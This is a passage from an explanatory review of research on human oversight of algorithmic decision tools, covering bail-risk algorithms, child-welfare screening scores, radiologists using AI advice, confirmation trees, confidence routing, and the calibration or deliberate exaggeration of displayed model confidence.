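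We can't easily tell whether those rejections were correct, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved after release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by using the random assignment, which should give both groups about the same proportion of people who would commit a crime if released on a signature. If more such crimes occur in one group, the judge must have set bail for fewer of the people who needed it there, and any remaining difference in the number of bail orders must come from people who did not need it. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not the rates themselves. For the algorithm alone, they could only calculate upper and lower limits, but these were enough to rank it below the judge on two of the three risks it covers. It tended to recommend bail for more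 people who would have caused no trouble.

The judge thus helped correct a tool that leaned towards severity, but would have done equally well without the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that there was only one judge, so the result may reflect one person's skill.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied many judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the people each judge released with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Here too, nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the people released by lenient judges.

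Overriding the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin to choose their overrides. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, reports that there were 62 judges, so only about six beat the algorithm.

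Those six or so judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and had similar years of experience, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also tended to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

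The two bail studies measure different things, so they may not really disagree about whether judges improve on algorithms. The Wisconsin error rate includes every needless bail order, so a tool that recommends bail too often will do badly even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant, so only the ranking matters. A judge could be good at correcting for a tool that is too harsh overall but bad at spotting the individual cases it gets wrong. Reviewers may therefore cope better with a shift in all the scores than with errors on particular cases, unless they know something specific about those cases, as the Allegheny screeners did.

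### Green's objection

Many laws assume that reviewers will correct mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts their shared assumption, because people tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release people and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

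Green argues that reviewers fail because the task is unreasonable. A government buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Training reduces the tendency to defer to machines but does not remove it.

His second complaint is that the promise of human review makes poor tools look safe and shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But police leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Allegheny County also cited its workers' discretion as a reason to expect few harmful side effects from its screening tool.

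Reviewers can also shift blame to the score. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and suggests that judges felt less exposed to blame if the decision went wrong. If the agency relies on the reviewer to catch errors while the reviewer relies on the score to deflect blame, neither has much reason to check the score.

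Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence mixes two problems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges follow algorithms blindly, and they cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. Judges in these courts override often, but in the wrong cases, which does the most damage when the algorithm is better than the judge. When the algorithm is broken, overriding it can do less harm and more good, and Green accepts that the Allegheny staff overrode many errors.

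Green's remedy for an algorithm that officials do not trust is to improve it or stop using it. But officials in Allegheny County did not yet know that anything was wrong, and until they found the fault, only the screeners could limit the damage. This is a good reason to keep reviewers, but not to rely on them alone. The screeners seem to have compensated for wrong scores one family at a time without realising that the software had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have noticed the fault if the screen had displayed the model's inputs. A routine check of live inputs against the records could have found it sooner.

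Green also proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, and win public approval. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can produce such evidence. Green therefore makes a stronger case that agencies shouldn't assume review works than that it rarely works.

### Where reviewers caught the errors

In the successful cases, reviewers had relevant information that the model did not. The Allegheny screeners had the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the history missing from the model's inputs. The Colorado teams had the current allegation. The best judges made good use of facts that the algorithm did not consider. By contrast, people in the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues were given the same picture as the model and had little other information.

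But having the evidence is not enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could check the biased predictions against symptoms and X-rays but did not know what was wrong with the model, whereas the Colorado workers knew exactly what their score left out. Grimon and Mills think that keeping the allegation out of the model may even have helped, because it reminded workers that part of the job was theirs alone. The group discussions may also have helped, but the Colorado trial had no individual reviewers for comparison.

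Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the score. Allegheny screeners could overrule even a mandatory label if they persuaded a supervisor, and they did so for 43% of the families labelled by mistake. Without that option, the faulty label would have determined the decision for all of these families.

Experience is the condition most likely to disappear. The Allegheny screeners had learned to read case files before the tool existed, and the study ended less than a year and a half after the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score beside the file, would catch the same errors. They suggest that these staff may need training to use the other sources of information.

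## The view that people and models should judge separately

An office could hide the model's score from new screeners so that they learn to read a file without it. Some researchers would hide it from experienced reviewers too, even if the model is well calibrated. A reviewer who sees the score has to judge the case and also work out when the model is wrong, and many people who are good at judging cases are bad at judging models. Without the score, she only has to judge the case, and her answer remains independent evidence, which is what made a second flag so informative in the example of the doctor and the rare disease. The office can then divide the cases between her and the model, combine their answers by a fixed rule, or let the model decide.

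### The average effect of advice

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's output, so the results are mostly about advice. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured by Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

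People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as a call screener does (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

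One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

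The bird result is evidence against hiding all scores, because hiding them in that case would have lost nine points. The meta-analysis is evidence against advice mainly where the model is better than the reviewer, though that is also where an office is most likely to buy one. It provides little evidence on whether separate judgement would do better. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 had a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The standard of comparison is also slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured performances has probably benefited from some luck.

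In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that included AI alone). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which had made no significant difference in the earlier review. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also left out simple predictive models, so the new review has little direct bearing on a child-welfare score. But it covers almost entirely different studies, which makes it less likely that the earlier shortfall came from a few badly chosen experiments.

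### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good model

To find out why people waste good advice, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw a model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some of them judged the same patients with and without the model, so the researchers could see how the advice changed their judgments. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

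The model used only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the model's by 18%. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The model's advice improved their judgements when it gave a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range.

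To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with somebody who combines evidence correctly. They used the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds).

Here "own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the condition before she sees the model's output. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more probable that output is if the patient has the condition than if not. For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and L takes account of what she already knows. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the model's evidence much less weight than their own. Underweighting the model's evidence would not by itself have made their decisions worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, only changes decisions that she ought to change.

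The harm came from double counting. In the best-fitting version, L did not account for what the radiologist already knew, as if she and the model had not looked at the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and the model gives one patient a 30% probability because of a faint shadow. The radiologist has also seen the shadow, and after reading the patient's history she puts the probability at 10%. If the model's prediction reflects no other evidence, she should keep her estimate at 10%. But if she treats the prediction as new evidence, her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:7, which is a probability of 30%. Giving the model too little weight would make this mistake smaller, but her estimate would still rise when it should not.

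For 22.5% of the judgements, double counting would move the radiologist in the opposite direction from the correct adjustment. Advice increased the average error on these judgements by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. It reduced the error by 0.095 on the quarter of judgements where double counting would move the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting. It slightly increased the error on the rest, and the effects cancelled out.

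Agarwal and colleagues then used the model's probability to calculate who should judge each case. Where the model was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who had seen its output. Where it was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. The best policy also depends on how the cost of a missed diagnosis compares with the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the model's output. Compared with having an unaided radiologist judge every patient, the most accurate policy would lead to fewer costly errors and save about $4.90 per patient.

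The study did not try this policy in a hospital. The calculation covers one condition at a time, and a radiologist who still has to read the X-ray for other conditions would save little time. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the model's help, and if all radiologists combined the evidence correctly, advice would be best for many more patients. The case for separation therefore depends on radiologists still making these errors after better training, which the experiment did not test.

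A computer could also combine both judgements for every patient, so that the radiologist didn't have to weigh them herself. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the model's had a 0.88 chance of ranking a patient with the condition above one without it, compared with 0.85 for the model alone. Radiologists who know about the formula may exaggerate their answers to sway the result, a problem Agarwal and colleagues leave to later work.

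### The hybrid confirmation tree

A hybrid confirmation tree is a simpler rule that needs no formula and no past data to set the weights. A reviewer and a model each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, another person decides the case.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this approach with ordinary advice on ten existing data sets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, they took every pair of people who had judged it without help and worked out the decision the tree would have produced.

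| Task | Model's accuracy | Tree's gain over advice (points) | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 1.49 |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 1.38 |
| Skin lesions, 24 cases | 83% | 4.7 | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 1.42 |
| Skin lesions, 196 cases | 80% | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 1.20 |
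| Book reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 2.2 | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 0.3 | 1.30 |

The tree was more accurate in all ten comparisons, by 4.45 points overall, although four of the ten results are compatible with no gain. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that included some form of explanation, and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so were poor at breaking ties.

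To see where the gain comes from, suppose each person is right with probability p, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. The tree is right when reviewer and model are both right, or when one of them is right and so is the tiebreaker:

accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m.

With p = 75% and m = 80%, this gives 86%. In the data, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, people with advice would be right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone.

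Real gains are smaller because people and models tend to find the same cases hard. When the model was right, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people given its advice switched to its answer. When it was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people given advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than giving people advice when the model was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong.

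This is a serious weakness if the model may be faulty. The models in these data sets were right 77% of the time, so the tree gained more than it lost. If the two differences stayed the same, advice would be better if the model's accuracy fell below about 53%. A model that is right 77% of the time overall can still be right less than 53% of the time for one group of families.

The tree ignores the model's stated confidence, so the overconfidence that made people lose five points in the photograph experiment would not affect it. But if the model's scores were all too high, like those of NICE Framingham, more patients would cross a fixed cut-off. Most of the extra false alarms would go to a tiebreaker if the first doctor disagreed with them, so one effect of the miscalibration would be more readings for the clinic.

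The comparison with advice slightly favors the tree, which uses up to 50% more people. Some of its advantage may come from the extra person rather than from people and models judging separately. Among the weakest third of reviewers, the tree beat advice by 17 points when the tiebreaker came from the strongest third, but did about a point worse than advice when the tiebreaker was also weak. The tiebreakers had also judged the case without knowing that anyone disagreed about it, and someone who knows they are settling a dispute may judge differently.

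Having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the score may not give an office the same benefit. People did this with the deepfake videos, the rearrest predictions and the smaller set of skin lesions, and the tree still did about five points better. Writing down an answer first protects it from the model's influence, but people are then slow to give it up when the model is right.

### How confidence routing works

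Confidence routing saves labour because people judge only the cases where the model's confidence is below a threshold. Researchers have also tried it in fact-checking.

To choose the threshold, an office needs past cases with known outcomes, the model's answers and confidence, and people's unaided answers to the same cases. A child-welfare office, for example, might have 1,000 such cases.

| Model's confidence | Files | Model right | Screener right |
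|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 400 | 380 | 320 |
| 80–89% | 200 | 170 | 160 |
| 70–79% | 200 | 150 | 156 |
| Below 70% | 200 | 120 | 150 |

The model alone gets 820 files right and the screener alone gets 786. With a threshold of 80%, the model decides the top two rows and the screener the bottom two, and together they get 856 right. With a threshold of 70%, they get 850 right, but the screener reads only 200 files instead of 400. A short-staffed office might accept six more mistakes to save 200 readings. It should then test its choice on other files, because the best threshold in one sample may be best partly by chance.

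Suppose the office keeps the threshold at 80%, and a software update adds ten points to the model's confidence on every file. The model now decides the third row, where the screener is better, and the total falls to 850. If the update instead subtracts ten points, the screener also has to read the second row, where the model is better. The total falls to 846, and she has 200 more files to read. The office could reverse either loss by using labelled files to choose a new threshold, since the model still ranks its answers in the same order. A uniform error is therefore dangerous mainly when an office assumes the stated confidence is accurate or does not notice that it has changed. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the first mistake by using their cases to estimate how often the model and the radiologists were wrong at each value of the model's output.

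Moving the threshold does not help when the model is overconfident about one group. In another set of 1,000 files, 100 might be about families who have just moved to the county. These families have no local record, and the model treats a missing record as a clean one.

| Families | Files | Model's stated confidence | Model right | Screener right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, clear record | 600 | 95% | 570 | 510 |
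| Settled, mixed record | 300 | 70% | 210 | 240 |
| New to the county | 100 | 95% | 50 | 80 |

With a threshold of 80%, the screener gets the mixed records, and 860 files are decided correctly. If she also got the new families, the total would be 890. But no threshold can send her the new families without also sending the 600 clear records, because the model's confidence is the same for both. The usual way of choosing a threshold would not reveal this problem, because the model is right on 620 of the 700 files with 95% confidence and the screener would be right on 590. The office would conclude that the model should decide all 700.

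As a result, no screener reads any of the 100 files where the model does worst. A screener who received the model's advice would at least open the file and might notice that the record was empty, and a confirmation tree would have a screener read every file. If errors were independent and the tiebreaker was as good as the first screener, the tree would judge 80 of the new families correctly but would require 50 extra readings. Under confidence routing, the office would have to compare the model's accuracy for separate groups, or regularly send people a random sample of the files that the model was confident about, to find the fault.

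### Responsibility, private information and cost

Many people object to separate judgement because a person should answer for decisions about bail, illness or a child's safety. The tree answers this objection well, because at least one person always reaches the final answer independently and cannot blame a score that she never saw. Even when a tiebreaker overrules a reviewer, it is clear who made the decision. Confidence routing does not answer the objection for the cases it gives to the model, because no person judges them. Many of the policies that Green examined restrict decisions made by a model alone, and Berger and colleagues note that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. An agency under such rules could use routing to decide which files get an additional reviewer, but it would then lose most of the savings.

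A more difficult objection is that the reviewer's private information is never combined with the model's. A fixed rule uses only the two answers, so it cannot take into account that a caller's remark about a new boyfriend matters more because of an old report in the county's database. The teams in the Colorado trial found injuries on a larger share of the children they visited when they had seen the score, apparently because it changed what they looked for in the call. A rule applied after the teams had reached their judgments could not have had this effect.

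Defenders of separate judgement can point out that the radiologists had private information too. They had a useful clinical history that the model lacked, but still failed to benefit from the model's advice. However, the radiologists and their model were looking at the same image, whereas the Colorado workers knew that their score left out the allegation, so they had little reason to count the same facts twice. This suggests that advice is safer when the reviewer and the model rely on different evidence and the reviewer knows what the difference is.

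Overlapping evidence is also a problem for the tree. In simulations from *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the tree does worse than the model alone when people and the model make nearly the same decisions and the model is more accurate. It may then be better to divide the cases between them, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, or to let the model decide them all.

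The tree requires 20–49% more readings than having one person judge each case, but 28–44% fewer than having three people vote on each case. In the six data sets that Berger and colleagues tested, it was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote. An office with few experienced staff can have them judge only the cases on which a junior reviewer and the model disagree. The experienced staff would then not see the cases in which the junior reviewer and the model make the same mistake, because a case is settled when those two agree.

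## The view that calibration is the wrong target for advice

An office can hide a score to stop reviewers from misusing it, or it can keep showing the score but change the number. Some researchers argue that advice is meant to produce good decisions, so an office should judge a displayed number by the decisions people make after seeing it. Calibration measures how well scores match outcomes but doesn't account for how people use them. If a reviewer regularly gives a calibrated 70% too little weight, showing her a higher number might lead her to the decision that 70% justifies.

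### Exaggerating on purpose

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks: dating a painting, recognising an American city, spotting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing from census data whether somebody had a high income. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then change their response. They knew the advice was right about 80% of the time but got no feedback on individual questions. The advice was actually the average of earlier participants' answers, and it was roughly calibrated.

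The researchers first gave 246 people unaltered advice, and these people adjusted their responses only about half the time. From this data the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would react to a piece of advice, and another to predict how far the person would move. They then looked for the change in stated confidence that would most improve the predicted final responses. If C is the log odds of the model's original confidence in its answer, the altered display shows a confidence with log odds

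αC + β,

and the answer itself stays the same. The β term sets a minimum. With β = 1, for example, the display never shows a confidence below 73%. The best-fitting β was large, so even answers that were little better than a guess appeared with a good deal of confidence.

Next, 50 new American participants per task randomly received either the original or the altered advice. The altered advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with the largest gains on paintings and cities. The researchers then repeated those two tasks with 50 British participants per task, without refitting the curve. The altered advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

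Overstating a model's confidence can help a user who discounts it. Suppose a screener takes ten points off the model's stated confidence because she doesn't quite trust it. On each of 100 files, she is 65% sure there is no danger, while the model's answer is "danger" with 70% confidence. Investigators would find danger in 70 of the files. She treats the 70% as 60%, keeps her own answer and is wrong 70 times. If the screen showed 80% instead, she would treat it as 70%, switch to the model's answer and be wrong only 30 times.

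The office can choose that 80% only because it knows the true figure is 70%. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that anyone starting with an uncalibrated model would have to calibrate it before working out how much to exaggerate. So even on this view, an office needs calibrated scores, though it does not show them.

### Why exaggeration worked

The advice in these experiments was more accurate than the people receiving it. The table shows accuracy in the first stage, before anyone altered the confidence.

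| Task | People alone | People with advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

In every row, people would have done better by always following the advice, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. A further experiment with 100 people on the painting task supports this explanation. Some participants saw the same very high confidence beside every answer, so they couldn't use it to decide which answers to trust. Their accuracy rose by 29.1 points, adjusted for their first responses, compared with 28.5 for people given the fitted curve and 19.0 for those given the original advice. With only about 25 people in each group, the first two figures are effectively equal. Exaggeration seems to have worked by persuading people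 to defer; it did not help them tell good advice from bad. Even people given the fitted curve were right only 82.7% of the time, well below the accuracy of the advice alone.

This may also explain why overconfidence reduced accuracy in the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, where the model was right 70% of the time and people 65%. Vodrahalli and colleagues simulated their altered display with advice of different quality and predicted a gain of 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 points at 75%. If that trend continued, the gain would disappear at about 73%. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that exaggerating the model's confidence helps when the model is much better than the reviewer. Replacing the reviewer with the model would improve accuracy even more in those cases, so exaggeration is mainly of interest to an office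 that must leave the decision to a person.

### When a calibrated score leaves no good rule

A second argument against calibration holds even if reviewers make no mistakes. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that a calibrated score can leave even a sensible reviewer without a good rule for using it. They call a reviewer rational if a rise in her own suspicion or in the model's score never makes her less willing to act. Using a calibrated risk score this way can be a mistake, though almost anyone would do so.

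Suppose a model scores 100 files at 20% and another 100 at 60%, and a screener has sorted the same files by whether the call worried her.

| Model's score | Screener | Files | Children in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | not worried | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 20% | worried | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | not worried | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 60% | worried | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The model is calibrated, since 20 of the first 100 children are in danger and 60 of the second 100 are. The screener's judgement is informative too, because 51% of the files that worried her involve danger, compared with 34% of the others. But when the model's score is high and the screener is worried, the child is less likely to be in danger than when only one of these is true. This could happen if a long record of earlier calls raises both the score and the screener's concern, and many of those records come from feuding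 relatives.

If needless visits and missed children count equally, the best rule is to investigate when exactly one of them is worried, which gets 162 of the 200 files right. No rational reviewer in the sense above would use that rule. The best she can do is investigate whenever either is worried, which gets 152 right. Good decisions are still possible, since a screener who had this table could use the first rule, but the theorem shows that a reviewer who sees only the scores is unlikely to discover how to make them.

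Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore want scores that are aligned with the reviewer's own confidence. With H for her confidence in the outcome before she sees the score, and B for the score, perfect alignment requires that

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The outcome must never become less common as the two rise. If this condition holds, some rational rule is also the best rule. If it fails slightly, the best rational rule does only slightly worse than the best rule, in proportion to the size of the failure.

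One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the reviewer's confidence. This is a form of multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups at once. In the example, the screener would first record whether the call worried her, and the display would then show 5%, 80%, 80% or 40%. A 50% cut-off on the new scores gets all 162 files right. The overall check was too coarse because it averaged over calls that worried the screener and calls that didn't, so this argument is a reason for more calibration rather than less.

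However, the new score already includes the screener's first judgement. If she weighs the score against that judgement again, she counts her own evidence twice, much as the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues counted the X-ray twice. She would do best to follow the new score, but then the software combines the two judgements by a fixed rule, as in separate judgement.

### Does alignment improve decisions?

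The 2023 evidence comes from 471 people who had done the painting, city, sarcasm and income tasks. People with advice ranked the answers better than the model alone only on the city task, where alignment was almost perfect. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and people's performance relative to the model did not consistently improve with alignment. On the income task, which had the worst alignment, people with advice nearly matched the model (79.9% against 80.0%, measured by the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one). On paintings, where alignment was much better, they fell further behind (82.0% against 86.7%). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez themselves ask readers to treat the result with caution.

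*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment on a single task, a card game with 703 players. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red. The player then saw a model's probability and could change the guess. Three groups of about 100 players used the same model, which was calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the model's probability implied, players tended to see fewer red cards, and vice versa. Their impressions were therefore often misleading when the model's probability needed correcting.

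When a first guess was wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. A calibration check would not have predicted this, since the least aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three. However, the groups also saw different cards, so an office can't use this difference to estimate what it would gain by changing its scores.

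A fourth group provides a better estimate. Its cards were chosen in the same misleading way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had used other people's earlier games to recalculate the model's scores for each of four levels of player confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended on the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong for players whose first guess was right but weak for the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data or finer adjustments, but so far the measured benefit of realigning a calibrated score is small.

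Alignment might matter more to reviewers who use a model for a long time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly people can learn when to trust a model. If a screener has four levels of confidence and the model has ten possible scores, she faces 40 combinations. She may have to learn what to do in each one if the model isn't aligned, but with perfect alignment she only needs a cut-off score for each of her four confidence levels.

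Regret is the total value lost during learning over T cases, compared with using the best rule from the start. With |H| levels of human confidence and |B| possible scores, every learning method has some problem on which its regret grows at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T). With perfect alignment, the paper's algorithm keeps the growth to √(|H| × T × log T), however many scores the model can give. These formulas describe how the loss grows, not its size, so an office can't use them to work out how many cases its screeners would need.

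The researchers tested the algorithm on records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Methods that looked for cut-offs learned faster than a method that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the outcome did not reliably become more common as the model's confidence rose. The learners in these tests were computer programs, and people may learn differently. The theory also assumes that the model doesn't change and that the learner always learns the right answer. A screener may never find out what was happening in a home that nobody visited, and a software update could change the cut-offs she has learned.

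### Offering options instead of a number

An office can also show no probabilities, which avoids the problem of how people interpret them. One method is a prediction set, in which the model gives a list of plausible answers and the reviewer chooses among them. A doctor might see "pneumonia or heart failure" instead of "pneumonia, 60%". In one version, called conformal prediction, developers use past cases to make the lists long enough to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. That share is an average across all cases, like overall calibration, so the lists could leave out the right answer much more often for one group of patients.

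*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that people using earlier systems of this kind were more accurate than either people or the model alone. The study extends the idea to a series of decisions. In it, 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 squares and the player puts out one burning square at a time. An AI agent scored every possible move, and the player could choose only moves with scores close to the best. A setting, ε, controlled how close the scores had to be. At ε = 0 the agent in effect made the decision, and at ε = 1 the player could choose any burning square.

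Players did best with ε at about 0.1. On a measure that counts the squares that catch fire, they did about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the agent alone. The 2.3% gain is small, and may be slightly inflated because the best of many settings was chosen from the same games. But few of the experiments on advice produced any improvement over a model that was much better than its users. Players did not have to work out when to trust the agent, because it had already removed the moves it rated as poor. The agent's scores did not have to be calibrated probabilities either, since the researchers chose ε by how well people played.

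This success may not carry over to child-welfare screening, where a screener has only two options, "investigate" and "do not investigate." If the software removes one, it makes the decision for her, and if it leaves both, it gives her no help. Narrowing a yes-or-no decision is therefore the same as confidence routing and has the same risks. Narrowing makes more sense for a doctor considering ten possible diagnoses, as long as the right one stays on the list.

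### Slanted arguments

Some evidence in favour of biased advice concerns arguments rather than scores. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making but Reduces Trust* (Lai and colleagues, 2025), about 2,500 people evaluated information with help from AI assistants, some of which had a political slant. People with slanted assistants did better and engaged more with the task than people with neutral ones, especially when the slant opposed their own views. They also trusted the slanted assistants less than the results justified.

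This does not show that a risk score should be wrong. A reader who disagrees with an argument can look for a weak step in its reasoning or think of a reply, and that effort may be what improved people's judgement. A false 80% beside a family's file gives the screener no reasoning to examine. Readers also often recognise a political slant and allow for it, whereas most people in the photograph experiment did not notice that their model's confidence was miscalibrated.

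### Reviewers who differ, learn or find out

The British results suggest that an exaggeration fitted to one group of people can work on a similar group. But reviewers within an office differ, and that experiment used one curve for everybody. Suppose the imaginary screener has a colleague who takes the model's confidence at face value. On another 100 files, she is 75% sure that there is no danger, while the model answers "danger" with 70% confidence, which is calibrated across all files. Danger is present in only 45 of these 100 because she has information the model lacks. If she is shown 70%, she keeps her answer and is wrong 45 times, but if she is shown the exaggerated 80%, she switches and is wrong 55 times.

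Professionals may also misuse advice in a way that exaggeration makes worse. Because the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues double counted information, a more confident display would have pushed them further in the wrong direction on some patients, even though they gave the model too little weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they say their approach would need an accurate model of how people respond.

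Reviewers can also learn to discount exaggerated confidence. Participants in the exaggeration experiments never found out which answers were right, so they could not discover that the stated confidence was too high. A screener who follows her cases for a year might notice that danger turns up in only 70% of the files marked 80%. If she then takes off another ten points, the exaggeration no longer works. The office could raise the number again, but it would eventually reach 100%.

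Advice that helps people with an immediate decision may also be bad for training them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practised with a model that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the model's answers. When everyone later worked without the model, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured as a mean squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed.

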